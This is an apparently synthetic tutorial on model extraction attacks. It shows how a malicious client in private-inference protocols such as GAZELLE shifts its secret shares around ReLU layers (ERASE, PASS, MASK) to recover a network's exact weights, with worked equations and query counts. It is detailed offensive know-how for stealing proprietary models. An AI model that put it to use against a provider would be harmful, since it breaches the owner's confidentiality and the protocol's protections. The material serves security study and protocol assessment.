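# Using ReLU activations to mask hidden values in model extraction attacks

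## Neural network layers, model extraction and private inference

A model extraction attack uses access to a trained model to work out its internal numbers or to build a copy that behaves like it. Many attacks on neural networks exploit the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. An attacker who can push chosen values inside the network below zero can mask them, which means the ReLU sets them to zero and removes them from the calculation. The attacker then observes how the remaining values affect the output and solves for the network's weights a few at a time.

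Masking is most damaging in private inference, where a customer's and a provider's computers run the model jointly without revealing their data to each other. An attacker who can only send inputs and read answers can also exploit the ReLU, but with far more effort.

### A small network by hand

A ReLU network alternates between linear layers and the ReLU function. A linear layer takes a list of numbers x and computes y = Wx + b, where W is a grid of weights and b is a list of biases. Training sets W and b. The network then applies ReLU(t) = max(0, t) to each entry of y. Each entry of y, before the ReLU, is the pre-activation of one neuron.

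Take a layer with two inputs and two neurons. The first neuron has weights (1, 2) and bias 0, the second has weights (3, −2) and bias −2, and the input is x = (1, 2). The pre-activations are

- first neuron: 1·1 + 2·2 + 0 = 5
- second neuron: 3·1 − 2·2 − 2 = −3

and the ReLU turns (5, −3) into (5, 0). Suppose a final linear layer scores two classes, A and B, with weights (1, 4) and bias −1 for A, and weights (−1, 2) and bias 3 for B:

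- class A: 1·5 + 4·0 − 1 = 4
- class B: −1·5 + 2·0 + 3 = −2

These scores are the logits. A has the higher logit, so the network predicts A. The weights 4 and 2 in the final layer had no effect on the logits for this input, because each multiplied a zero.

Convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights across an image, fit the same formula. In *SEEK*, Chen and Fan (2022) treat them as linear layers in which W is mostly zeros and the same few weights recur in many places. The ReLU does not fit the formula, and it is the main obstacle to extraction. In *MUSE*, a set of conference slides, Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues point out that a network without its non-linear layers would be a linear system. Consecutive linear layers combine into one, so anyone who saw the logits of a network with d inputs could recover the combined weights in d + 1 queries. The all-zero input gives the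 bias, and each input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere gives one column of the matrix after subtracting the bias.

### What counts as extraction

"Stealing a model" can mean several things, and claims about attacks are hard to compare without knowing which one is meant. The usual vocabulary comes from *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019).

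Exact extraction means recovering every weight of the original network. Jagielski and colleagues call this goal a strawman for an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs, because many different ReLU networks behave identically. In the example above, doubling the first neuron's weights to (2, 4) raises its pre-activation to 10. Halving its outgoing weights, from 1 and −1 to 0.5 and −0.5, then brings the logits back to 4 and −2. The two networks also give the same logits for every other input, so an attacker cannot tell them apart by querying them.

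The next best result for an attacker is a functionally equivalent model, which gives the same outputs as the target on every possible input, even if its weights differ. A weaker goal is fidelity, where the copy agrees with the target, including its mistakes, on inputs drawn from some typical collection. An attacker who only wants a working product may accept an even weaker result, a copy that is right about as often as the target.

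Jagielski and colleagues show that checking whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even with both sets of weights, so researchers usually measure agreement on a sample of inputs instead. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) rebuilt small networks using some inside information and reached between 98.9% and 99.9% agreement on 5,000 fresh inputs for their two smallest targets. When they withheld the target's true weights from the step that determines the sign of each neuron's weights, the signs were less accurate but agreement stayed high. High agreement should therefore concern an owner who fears a rival product, but it does not show that anyone has the weights.

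Model owners have two broad reasons to care about extraction, which Jagielski and colleagues label theft and reconnaissance. Theft is a financial concern. They cite a 340-million-parameter model that cost $61,000 in hardware for a single training run, and note that the search for a good design often costs more than the final training. Providers recover these costs by charging for predictions, typically per query, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025). A copy undercuts that business. Reconnaissance means using the copy to prepare a different attack. With the extracted weights, an attacker can search offline for adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that the model errs) or test whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

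### What the client can touch and see

How much an attacker can recover depends heavily on the access the service gives its clients. An assessor has to distinguish three cases.

The most restrictive service returns only a class label, such as "cat" for a submitted picture. Biswas and colleagues note that a label from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, or just under 10 bits per query for a thousand classes.

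A service that returns logits reveals far more, since each query yields K separate numbers, often to many decimal places. A service can also return something in between, such as the label with its probability, or the probabilities of the top few classes. The full list of probabilities is equivalent to the logits for most purposes, because taking logarithms recovers the logits up to the same constant added to all of them.

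In private inference, the client still receives either logits or a label at the end, but it also helps compute each layer. For every hidden value that passes through a ReLU, the client handles one number, which it can alter before passing it on.

Two label-only results suggest how much it helps an attacker to participate in the computation. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) carried out the first complete extraction of trained deep ReLU networks from class labels alone, with no inside information. Their targets had 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16 neurons each. Four years earlier, Chen and Fan had extracted ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, using an average of 45.8 model calls per parameter. Their attacker also saw only class labels, but it was a client in a private inference protocol and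 tampered with the hidden values. Chen and Fan add that such a client can aim for exact extraction, which is out of reach from inputs and outputs alone.

### Private inference, step by step

*GAZELLE* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) explains why a service would let its clients handle hidden values, using the example of a hospital that has trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from retinal images. If the hospital publishes the model, it can no longer charge for it, and the weights may reveal something about the patients whose images were used in training. If it runs an ordinary web service, users must send their medical images, which they may not want to share and the hospital may not want to hold. Private inference is meant to avoid both problems by giving the user the prediction without revealing the model to the user or anything about the image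 to the hospital.

The relevant protocols combine two tools. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so it suits linear layers. The ReLU needs a comparison with zero, so the two parties compute it with a joint protocol in which each supplies a private input and neither sees the other's. The following example uses the same small network, with the hospital as server and the user as client.

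1. The client encrypts its input (1, 2) under a key that only the client holds, and sends it to the server.
2. The server computes Wx + b on the encrypted numbers. It now holds an encryption of (5, −3), which it cannot read.
3. The server picks a random pad for each value, say −7 and 20, subtracts the pads under encryption and sends back the result. The client decrypts it and finds 12 and −23.
4. Both parties feed their numbers into the joint ReLU protocol. Inside it, 12 and −7 add up to 5, while −23 and 20 add up to −3. The ReLU gives 5 and 0, and the protocol splits these again with fresh pads. The client might now hold −26 and 4, and the server 31 and −4.
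5. The client encrypts −26 and 4 and sends them over. The server adds 31 and −4 under encryption, which leaves it with an encryption of (5, 0), ready for the next linear layer.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the last linear layer. The server can then send its share of the result to the client, which adds the two shares to get the logits. Alternatively, the parties can run one more joint protocol to find the largest logit, so that the client learns only the label.

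The pairs of numbers in steps 3 and 4 are secret shares. The value 5 exists only as the client's 12 and the server's −7, and neither share alone reveals anything about it. This strictly requires arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock. Modulo 100, for example, −7 becomes 93, and 12 + 93 = 105 wraps around to 5. If the server draws its pad uniformly from the 100 possibilities, then for each value the client might suspect, exactly one pad would have produced 12. Since all pads are equally likely, the client learns nothing about the value from seeing 12. The protocol represents negative values by treating results above half the modulus as negative.

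GAZELLE's joint ReLU protocol is a garbled circuit, a network of logic gates that one party scrambles and the other evaluates without learning the values on its wires. The circuit adds the two shares, tests whether the sum is negative, and adds a fresh pad to the result. Another protocol, *UFO* (2026), replaces homomorphic encryption in the linear layers with oblivious transfer, in which one party receives one of two messages without the sender learning which. The client and server still hold each hidden value as shares that add up to the true value, which is the property that matters for masking.

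The division of labour has made the approach fairly fast. CryptoNets, an earlier system that ran the whole network under homomorphic encryption, took 297.5 seconds to run a small digit-recognition network and had to replace the ReLU with a squaring function. Juvekar and colleagues ran a network on the same digit dataset in 30 milliseconds. *OptiPrime* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran ResNet-18 on full-size photographs in 2.9 seconds and the larger ResNet-50 in 14.6 seconds.

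### Semi-honest parties and malicious clients

This protects the weights only if both parties follow the protocol. Cryptographers call parties semi-honest, or honest but curious, if they run the software as written but may keep and study every message they receive. The protocol formally guarantees that a semi-honest client learns nothing about the weights beyond what the output reveals.

The guarantee does not cover everything about the model. GAZELLE reveals the number of layers and the size of each, unless the server adds extra padding to disguise them, and *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) assumes that both sides know the architecture. The guarantee also does not cover what the outputs reveal. A client that follows every step can still choose its inputs carefully and study the answers, as it could with an ordinary web service.

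Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, in *Muse* (2021), thought it unwise to rely on this condition because clients "are many, have varying incentives, and can behave arbitrarily". The accompanying slides add that clients can easily remain anonymous. They trusted the server more because, as Xu and colleagues retell the argument, a server is usually a fixed machine maintained by a reputable organisation, whereas its clients may be thousands of arbitrary parties. The resulting threat model has a semi-honest server and a malicious client, who may depart from the protocol in any way. *CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) still uses this model.

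Reputation and contracts deter clients from cheating only if someone can catch them. Many services, such as a hospital that serves a dozen clinics under contract, know their clients in a way that a public website does not. But in step 4, a client can still feed in a number other than the 12 it received and so shift the hidden value. Chen and Fan observe that the server cannot detect the change, since every share looks random to it. A contract therefore gives the server little protection against a breach it cannot detect, and none against an intruder who has taken over a clinic's computer.

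Lehmkuhl and colleagues also supported the argument with an attack in which a malicious client learned the weights with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that used only inputs and outputs. To stop the attack, they then built a protocol that attaches a check value to the client's shares.

The semi-honest assumption is still common five years later. *UFO* describes malicious security in a footnote as an important direction but not its focus. Yu and colleagues describe honest-but-curious parties as the standard model for protocols of this type. Two of the co-authors, Si Chen and Junfeng Fan, had already published the attack on ResNet-18. A recent publication date is therefore no evidence that a protocol withstands a malicious client, so an assessor has to check which threat model its designers assumed.

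## How shifting a hidden value switches a ReLU on or off

A malicious client can change its own secret share to shift a hidden value that it cannot read. A large enough shift lets the client decide whether the ReLU outputs zero or lets the value through.

### Changing a value without reading it

In the worked example, the client's share of the hidden value 5 was 12 and the server's was −7. Suppose the client feeds 2 into the joint ReLU protocol instead of 12. The circuit adds 2 and −7, gets −5, and outputs zero. The client has lowered the hidden value by 10 without knowing its value or even its sign.

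The same step works on any pair of shares. Call the hidden value y and the server's random pad r, so that the client holds y − r and the server holds r. If the client uses y − r + d instead, the two shares add up to y + d. *SMT-Boosted Security Types and Correctness for Low-Level MPC* (2026) gives the general rule that adding two sharings part by part produces a sharing of the sum. MPC is multiparty computation, the wider field that includes private inference. Here the second sharing is d for the client and 0 for the server, so the client needs no help from the server.

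The client can shift y by changing its own share, but it cannot double y or reverse its sign this way. If y = 5 is split into shares of 12 for the client and −7 for the other party, doubling the client's share gives 24 − 7 = 17, which is 5 + 12, not 2 · 5. Sending 0 gives −7, which is 5 − 12. Any change the client makes to its share shifts y by the number it sends minus the number it received, and it knows both.

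The client gets a second chance after the ReLU, when it encrypts its share of the output and returns it to the server. In the example the circuit has output 0. If the server's fresh pad is 31, the client's fresh share is −31. By returning −28 instead, the client makes the total 3. Chen and Fan use both shifts, and together they turn the ReLU into

z = ReLU(y + d) + g

where y is the pre-activation, z is the number that enters the next linear layer, and the client chooses d and g separately for each neuron. An honest client sets both to zero.

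Chen and Fan treat the whole service as a function with extra inputs. Besides the picture, the client supplies shifts that are applied before and after each non-linear layer. In the small network from the previous section, an ordinary user chooses two numbers per query, while a malicious client chooses six, four of which act directly on the hidden layer.

The server sees neither shift, because d is part of the client's private input to the joint protocol and g arrives encrypted. Juvekar and colleagues require an encryption scheme in which nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish the encryptions of any two messages, so the server cannot tell an encryption of −28 from one of −31. The server cannot drop this requirement, because it also keeps the client's picture private. The server also cannot look for strange predictions, because only the client receives the result in GAZELLE, but it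 can still count queries.

### ERASE, PASS and MASK

Let D be a number larger than |y| for every pre-activation in a layer. The client can then use the formula in three ways.

ERASE sets d = −D. Since y − D is negative whatever y was, the ReLU outputs zero and z = g. The next layer therefore receives the numbers the client chose for g instead of anything the earlier layers computed.

PASS sets d = D and g = −D. Since y + D is positive, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and subtracting D gives z = y + D − D = y, as if the ReLU were not there.

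MASK applies PASS at chosen positions and ERASE, with g = 0, at all the others. Only the chosen values reach the next layer.

Here is the arithmetic for a layer with pre-activations y = (2, 0, −1, 4) and D = 10. The ERASE row uses g = (0, 1, 0, 0) as an example, and the MASK row keeps the first and third positions.

| Use | d | y + d | After the ReLU | g | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, −1, 4) | (2, 0, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 4) |
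| ERASE | (−10, −10, −10, −10) | (−8, −10, −11, −6) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| PASS | (10, 10, 10, 10) | (12, 10, 9, 14) | (12, 10, 9, 14) | (−10, −10, −10, −10) | (2, 0, −1, 4) |
| MASK | (10, −10, 10, −10) | (12, −10, 9, −6) | (12, 0, 9, 0) | (−10, 0, −10, 0) | (2, 0, −1, 0) |

ERASE gives the client more control than inputs alone usually do. An attacker who can only submit pictures would have to find one that produces (0, 1, 0, 0) at this layer, and there may be none. Chen and Fan instead zero the outputs of the ReLU and add the values they want. If g is zero everywhere, the next layer's pre-activations are its biases. If g has a single non-zero entry, they are the biases plus a multiple of one column of weights, which is the starting point for solving for the weights.

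### Negative values survive PASS

Without a shift, a ReLU turns both −1 and −100 into zero, so no later layer can distinguish them. In the table, the honest client's z has lost the −1, while PASS preserves it. The slides by Srinivasan and colleagues describe this loss of information as the obstacle their attack overcomes. The client shifts its share to make the hidden value positive, then removes the shift after the ReLU.

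In the small network from the previous section, the ReLU turned (5, −3) into (5, 0) and the logits were 4 and −2. With PASS on both neurons, the −3 gets through:

- class A: 1·5 + 4·(−3) − 1 = −8
- class B: −1·5 + 2·(−3) + 3 = −8

A's logit has fallen by 12 and B's by 6, in proportion to the two weights, 4 and 2, that were invisible before.

If the client applies PASS to every ReLU, the network becomes linear. Here the logits are 13x₁ − 6x₂ − 9 for A and 5x₁ − 6x₂ − 1 for B on every input, so three queries are enough to find all six coefficients. However, these coefficients do not determine the individual weights. The 13, for example, is 1·1 + 4·3, which combines weights from both layers, and many other pairs of layers would give the same number. The linear network is also not a working copy of the model, because honest users get their predictions from a network that still has its ReLUs.

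The client needs ERASE or MASK to separate the layers. If it keeps only the second neuron, then z = (0, −3) and the logits are −13 and −3. The first neuron's weights no longer affect the answer, so masking divides one large problem with many unknowns into smaller ones.

### What the attacker has to know

The client needs to know at least how many layers the model has, how many values each layer contains and where the ReLUs are, because otherwise it could not tell which share belongs to which neuron. Taking part in the protocol reveals most of this. Fang and colleagues point out that in SIMC, an earlier protocol built to resist malicious clients, the client can easily distinguish the computation of a linear layer from a garbled circuit, so it always knows which layer the parties are working on.

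GAZELLE, by Juvekar and colleagues, also hides which layers are convolutional, how large their filters are and how far the filters move at each step. Hiding these details doesn't stop the client from shifting a value, because the shift acts on the result of a linear layer however the server computed it. A client that doesn't know the filter size can treat the layer as a general grid of weights W, but it then has more entries to find.

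Some architectures require shifts in more than one place. In ResNet-18, some linear layers receive the sum of two earlier branches, so the client has to control both branches to set the layer's input. Other networks apply max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small group, before the ReLU. In a group containing 2 and 4, the 4 would normally hide the 2. If the client adds −10 to the 4, it becomes −6, and max-pooling outputs the 2 instead. Chen and Fan use this method to expose one member of a group at a time.

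The client also needs a bound on |y|, which can be loose. Consider a first layer whose filters cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, which makes 27 weights per neuron. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and no weight or bias exceeds 1 in size, then |y| is at most 27 + 1 = 28, and D = 30 is safe. Real pre-activations will usually be much smaller, but D = 30 and D = 300 give the same z, provided that y + D does not exceed the range of the protocol's number format and wrap around. For deeper layers, the client can create a bound by using ERASE with g = 0 in one layer, which makes the next layer's pre-activations equal to its biases, whatever picture the client submitted.

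No hidden value, weight or random pad appears on either list, which matters because the client must choose its shifts without knowing any of them. In *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) say a key challenge for attacks of this kind is that the attacker must choose the error independently of the secret values. ERASE and PASS meet this requirement because one choice of D works for every y within the bound. A more selective change, such as raising only values between 1 and 2, would require the client to know which values those were.

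### When D is too small

If D is too small, ERASE and PASS fail on different values. ERASE fails on large positive values, since y − D is still positive and the ReLU lets the remainder through. PASS fails on large negative values, because y + D is still negative, the ReLU cuts it to zero, and subtracting D leaves −D in place of y. For any positive D, the results are

- ERASE: z = max(0, y − D) + g
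- PASS: z = max(y, −D)

For y = (2, 0, −1, 4) again, but with D = 3, PASS still works because the lowest value is only −1. ERASE leaves 4 − 3 = 1 in the fourth position, so the next layer receives g + (0, 0, 0, 1). With D = 0.5, PASS also fails and gives (2, 0, −0.5, 4).

ERASE therefore needs D to be at least the highest pre-activation, and PASS needs D to be at least the absolute value of the most negative one. Setting D to an upper bound on |y| meets both conditions, which is convenient for MASK, where the client uses ERASE and PASS at once and does not know which positions hold the extreme values.

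The protocol does not detect when D is too small, and the client may get a wrong answer that looks plausible. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has weights (3, −2, 5, 6) and bias 1, and the client can somehow learn its pre-activation. After a complete ERASE with g = (0, 1, 0, 0), the pre-activation is −2 + 1 = −1. With D = 3, the stray 1 in the fourth position adds 6, which raises the result to 5. If the client already knew the bias, it would conclude that the second weight is 4 instead of −2.

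A client that measured the bias in the same faulty way would still get the weight right, because the stray value cancels. With g = 0 and the same picture, the neuron's pre-activation is 1 + 6 = 7, and 5 − 7 = −2. However, the client would get the wrong bias, 7.

A client that sees logits can check for this mistake by submitting two different pictures. Provided no other connection carries information around the layer, the logits will be the same for both if ERASE has worked across the whole layer. If they differ, D was too small somewhere. The check is less sensitive when the service returns only a label, because a small stray value may not change the winning class.

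### Additive errors in other protocols

The cryptography lets a thief make these shifts, and the ReLU makes them useful. In *Circuits Resilient to Additive Attacks with Applications to Secure Computation*, Genkin, Ishai and colleagues (2015) studied simple protocols that are secure only if everyone follows the rules. They modelled the computation as a circuit of additions and multiplications. For the protocols covered by their proof, they showed that a cheater can do no more than add chosen numbers to the values on the circuit's wires, without seeing those values. This limit does not automatically apply to GAZELLE, because those protocols use secret sharing throughout, while GAZELLE combines it with homomorphic encryption. But a cheater can still shift a shared value in GAZELLE, as the example with shares 12 and −7 showed.

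An attacker may be able to add errors in other places too, depending on how the protocol computes the ReLU. Some protocols compute it as b · y, where the secret bit b is 1 if y is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Jagielski and colleagues show that a cheating party can flip b by adding an error at the last gate of the comparison. The output is then min(0, y), which keeps negative values and replaces positive ones with zero. For the example layer, this gives (0, 0, −1, 0). If the attacker first adds −10 to make every value negative, the output is y − 10, and adding 10 afterwards restores y, as in PASS but with the signs reversed.

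They attacked joint training, in which several parties train a model on their combined data without revealing that data to one another. They say additive attacks work against nearly all protocols that assume the parties follow the rules. They found ways to shift, cancel or rescale a model's training updates using only additive errors, and used these to build attacks that corrupt the model or reconstruct exact training examples. They tested the attacks by simulating the errors on unencrypted data, which is a reasonable way to measure the effect on a model but is not a test against a deployed system.

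Protocols that withstand malicious parties need additional mechanisms. *SoK* (2025), a survey of multiparty computation, gives the example of zero-knowledge proofs, which let a party prove, without revealing its data, that it followed the protocol.

An assessor can often recognise a vulnerable protocol from its description. Srinivasan and colleagues list CrypTFlow2, Delphi, GAZELLE, SecureML, MiniONN and EzPC as semi-honest protocols in which both parties hold additive shares of each layer's output. In such protocols, the client can shift hidden values unless the server can verify that the client returns the same share it received.

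## Recovering the weights when the service returns logits

A malicious client that receives logits can recover the weights by solving linear equations. It reads the output layer's weights directly, uses them to solve for the previous layer's weights, and works back to the first layer.

The Muse attack by Lehmkuhl and colleagues is of this kind. The slides show it using PASS, and Jagielski and colleagues also credit it with the shift behind ERASE. Chen and Fan describe the result as a linear system that the client can solve with enough queries. The last-to-first order, the masked equations and the rank condition below are reconstructed from the algebra, so the original attack may arrange its queries differently.

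### Reading the output layer

The output layer computes logits = Vz + c, where z is the list of outputs from the last hidden layer, V holds the weights and c holds the biases. If the client applies ERASE to the last hidden layer with g = 0, every entry of z is zero and the logits equal c. If the client then repeats the query with a 1 in the first entry of g, the logits equal c plus the first column of V. Each remaining column takes one more query.

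The small network from the first section has two hidden neurons, so three queries are enough:

| g | Logit A | Logit B | Change from the first query |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | 3 | |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | (1, −1) |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 5 | (4, 2) |

The first row gives the biases, −1 and 3. The last column gives the weights from the hidden neurons to the two classes. The client has found six numbers in three queries, regardless of which picture it submitted.

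This also explains why a tampering client can recover the exact weights. An honest user cannot distinguish the original network from the rescaled one in the first section, but a tampering client can, because it adds exactly 1 after the ReLU, where the two networks differ. With g = (1, 0), the original network returns logits of 0 and 2, and the rescaled network returns −0.5 and 2.5.

The client can also add a larger number. If the service rounds its logits to two decimal places, adding 100 instead of 1 and dividing the change by 100 makes the rounding error in the weight a hundred times smaller. The only limit is the range of the protocol's number format.

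If the service returns probabilities, the client knows the logits only up to a common constant. It can then find each column of V up to a constant added to all its entries, which does not affect the probabilities. For counting equations, such a service has one fewer logit.

### Too few equations for a wide layer

Once the client knows V and c, it can try to recover the weights W and biases b of the last hidden layer. The layer's pre-activations are y = Wx + b, and if the client applies PASS to all of them, the logits are Vy + c. The client could read b and W one column at a time, as it did with c and V, if it could solve this for y, but n logits give only n equations, and a hidden layer usually has many more than n neurons.

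Take a network with two inputs, four hidden neurons, two logits and no biases:

- hidden weights W, one row per neuron: (2, −1), (0, 3), (−1, 1), (4, −2)
- output weights V, one row per logit: (1, 0, 2, 1), (0, 1, 1, −1)

The client has already found V and wants W. It submits the input (1, 0), for which y is the first column of W, and passes all four positions. The logits are 4 and −5, so

- y₁ + 2y₃ + y₄ = 4
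- y₂ + y₃ − y₄ = −5

The true values, (2, 0, −1, 4), satisfy both equations, but so do (4, −5, 0, 0) and infinitely many other lists.

Submitting more pictures doesn't solve the problem. As long as the client passes every position, the logits depend on W only through the product VW, which has four entries here, while W has eight. The client needs to see the same four pre-activations in different combinations, which masking provides.

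The client submits (1, 0) again but keeps only positions 1 and 2. The logits are now 2 and 0, so y₁ = 2 and y₂ = 0. Next it keeps only positions 3 and 4, which gives logits of 2 and −5:

- 2y₃ + y₄ = 2
- y₃ − y₄ = −5

Adding the equations gives 3y₃ = −3, so y₃ = −1 and y₄ = 4. The first column of W is (2, 0, −1, 4).

For the input (0, 1), the first mask gives logits of −1 and 3, so y₁ = −1 and y₂ = 3. The second gives 0 and 3:

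- 2y₃ + y₄ = 0
- y₃ − y₄ = 3

This time 3y₃ = 3, so y₃ = 1 and y₄ = −2, and the second column is (−1, 3, 1, −2). Together the two columns give the four rows of W.

The client has found eight weights in four queries. It would normally use two more queries, with the input (0, 0) and the same two masks, to read the four hidden biases, which are zero here. The output layer takes five queries, one for its biases and one for each hidden neuron. Including the two for the hidden biases, that makes 11 queries for 22 parameters, or two parameters per query from a service that returns two logits.

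The client can use the query that passed all four positions as an optional check. Since the biases are zero, the two masked results for the input (1, 0) should add up to the unmasked one, and they do: (2, 0) + (2, −5) = (4, −5). If the output biases were not zero, the client would first subtract them from each result. If the sum didn't match the unmasked result, the client would know that D was too small or that it had misidentified a position.

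### Choosing which neurons to keep together

Any two of the four neurons could have shared a query in this example, but this is not true for every V. Suppose the fourth column of V were (4, 2), twice the third column (2, 1), instead of (1, −1). Keeping positions 3 and 4 would then give 2y₃ + 4y₄ from one logit and y₃ + 2y₄ from the other. The second is half the first, so the client would have only one independent equation for two unknowns. The client could avoid this by pairing position 1 with position 3, and position 2 with position 4.

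The client can solve for the kept pre-activations if their columns in V are linearly independent, which means that no column is a weighted sum of the others. The largest number of independent columns is the rank of V, which can't exceed the number of logits because V has one row per logit. Since the client already knows V, it can work out suitable groups of pre-activations to keep without querying the service.

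One query can resolve at most as many neurons as the rank of V, but some layers need more queries than the rank suggests. If the columns of V were (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1), the rank would be 2, but the first three neurons would each need a separate query because their columns are multiples of one another. A neuron whose column is all zeros has no effect on any logit, so no mask on its own layer will reveal it. Two columns that are almost multiples of each other are still linearly independent, but solving the equations with them magnifies any rounding error in the logits.

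### Working back through deeper layers

Earlier layers need nothing new except a longer chain of PASS settings. Suppose one more hidden layer, with weights W₂ and biases b₂, lies between the target layer and the output. If the client passes every value in both layers, the logits are

V(W₂y + b₂) + c = (VW₂)y + (Vb₂ + c)

where y is again the list of pre-activations in the target layer. The client has already recovered V, W₂, b₂ and c, so it can calculate the matrix A = VW₂ and the constant Vb₂ + c. The problem then has the same form as before, with A in place of V. Each further layer adds another known matrix to the product.

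For a target layer anywhere in the network, the client uses

- ERASE on the layer before, with g set to the input it wants the target layer to receive
- MASK on the target layer, to keep one group of neurons
- PASS on every later layer

ERASE cuts off all the earlier layers, so the client doesn't need to know their weights. If the target is the first hidden layer, there is nothing to erase, so the client submits the input it wants.

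Working backwards also makes it easier to choose D. The client knows the later weights, so it can calculate how large the values it injects could become on their way to the output.

The order isn't necessary, because the client could measure A instead of calculating it. It would apply ERASE to the target layer, add 1 at one position and PASS everything later, and the change in the logits would be one column of A. Measuring all of A for a layer with m neurons would take m + 1 extra queries. The client could then attack the layers in any order or divide them among several accounts. It would also avoid building A from weights that already contain small errors, which matters in deep networks.

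### Counting the queries

A layer with p inputs and m neurons has (p + 1)m weights and biases. To recover them, the client needs p + 1 different inputs, one for the biases and one for each column of weights. For each input it needs m/r masks, rounded up, where r is the rank of A, provided the columns of A can be divided into that many linearly independent groups. The client therefore makes about one query for every r weights and biases. In the best case, r equals the number of logits, n. This is consistent with Chen and Fan's comparison of attacks, which lists the Muse attack as using 1/n_c model calls per parameter, where n_c appears to be the number of classes.

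A network for recognising handwritten digits might have 784 inputs (28 × 28 pixels), 128 hidden neurons and 10 logits. Its hidden layer has 785 × 128 = 100,480 weights and biases. With ten neurons per query, the client needs 13 masks for each of 785 inputs, or 10,205 queries, plus 129 for the output layer. If the same network returned a single number, the client would need 100,609 queries in total.

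A narrow layer later in the network makes the weights harder to recover, because the client can learn about earlier layers only through that layer's output. Suppose a layer with a single neuron sits between the target layer and three logits. If the neuron's input weights are (1, 2, −1) and its output weights to the logits are 2, 5 and −3, the rows of A are (2, 4, −2), (5, 10, −5) and (−3, −6, 3). All three are multiples of (1, 2, −1), so the three logits give only one independent equation.

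In the digit network, a layer of five neurons between the 128 hidden neurons and the ten logits would limit the rank to 5. The client would need 26 masks per input instead of 13, and recovering the first layer would take 20,410 queries, twice as many as before. That is still a modest number, so a narrow layer slows the attack but doesn't prevent it. The narrow layer has less effect if a skip connection, which carries values around one or more layers, bypasses it.

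Recovering the weights is easier if a protocol shows the client more than the logits. In some designs for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the server encrypts only the linear layers and reveals hidden values to the client in shuffled order. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes an attack in which the client rearranges the values from different queries into a common order, which need not be the original one, and then solves a linear system for the weights. In tests on Pythia-70m and GPT-2, the attack closely approximated the weights but did not recover the order of their rows and columns. The client doesn't need to mask hidden values in this attack, because each one it sees supplies a separate equation.

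### Convolutions, pooling and skip connections

Image classifiers consist mainly of convolutional layers, to which the same equations apply. These layers are easier for the client to recover than fully connected layers of the same size, because the client only has to find each repeated weight once.

For example, suppose a one-dimensional filter with weights (2, −1, 3) slides along five inputs, and inputs beyond the ends count as zero. Each neuron computes 2 times the input to its left, minus the input at its own position, plus 3 times the input to its right. The layer's matrix has 25 entries but only three different weights. If the client injects (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), the pre-activations are (0, 3, −1, 2, 0), which contain all three weights in reverse order around the position of the 1.

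In an image network, the values between layers form a stack of grids, called channels, and a separate small filter connects each input channel to each output channel. One injected value in an input channel reveals all the filters applied to that channel. The client therefore needs one input per channel, plus one for the biases, instead of one per pixel. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 36,864 weights, while the equivalent matrix for grids of 56 × 56 pixels would have about 40 billion entries, most of them zero.

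Many networks average each channel over all its positions shortly before the output. Once the client has passed every later ReLU, this can give all positions in a channel the same column in A. If the one-dimensional example fed into such an average, the client would see only (3 − 1 + 2)/5 = 0.8 if it passed all five positions, so it would have to keep one of the three positions at a time. Neurons in different channels can still share a query, as long as their columns are independent.

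The repetition can also help the client. To improve accuracy in their label-only attack, Chen and Fan inject non-zero values at regular intervals so that the same filter weight appears at many positions at once. With logits, a client could keep all the copies and measure their combined effect, which is larger than a single copy's and so less sensitive to rounding.

The client recovers each linear step as a whole. A normalisation layer often follows a convolution, rescaling each channel and adding a constant. Chen and Fan treat this as another linear layer and merge it with the convolution. The equations give the merged weights, but the client can't tell how much of each weight came from the convolution and how much from the normalisation. A copy built from the merged weights still makes the same predictions.

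Skip connections add a term to the equations, because the input that the client injects may reach the logits both through the target layer and around it. To isolate the target layer's contribution, the client can repeat the query with the whole layer erased and subtract the result. This takes one extra query for each input, unless the client has already recovered the weights along the other route and can calculate that route's contribution.

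### Results of the Muse attack

The slides by Srinivasan and colleagues report that the attack needs 24 to 312 times fewer queries than the black-box attack (one limited to inputs and outputs) in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020). The abstract of the paper by Srinivasan and colleagues gives the range as 22 to 312.

Carlini and colleagues tested networks that return a single number. With one logit, the masking attack should need about one query per weight, so its expected advantage equals the number of queries per weight that the black-box attack used:

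| Layer sizes | Weights | Black-box queries | Black-box queries per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 24 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2,970,000 | 30 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 92 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 206 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 140,000 | 227 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 65,500 | 312 |

The lowest and highest ratios match the slides' range of 24 to 312. This suggests that the Muse attack did use about one query per weight on these networks, and that the comparison left out the biases. (Carlini and colleagues print 420 parameters for the 10-20-20-1 network, but its layer sizes give 620. With 420, the ratio would be 334, outside the published range.)

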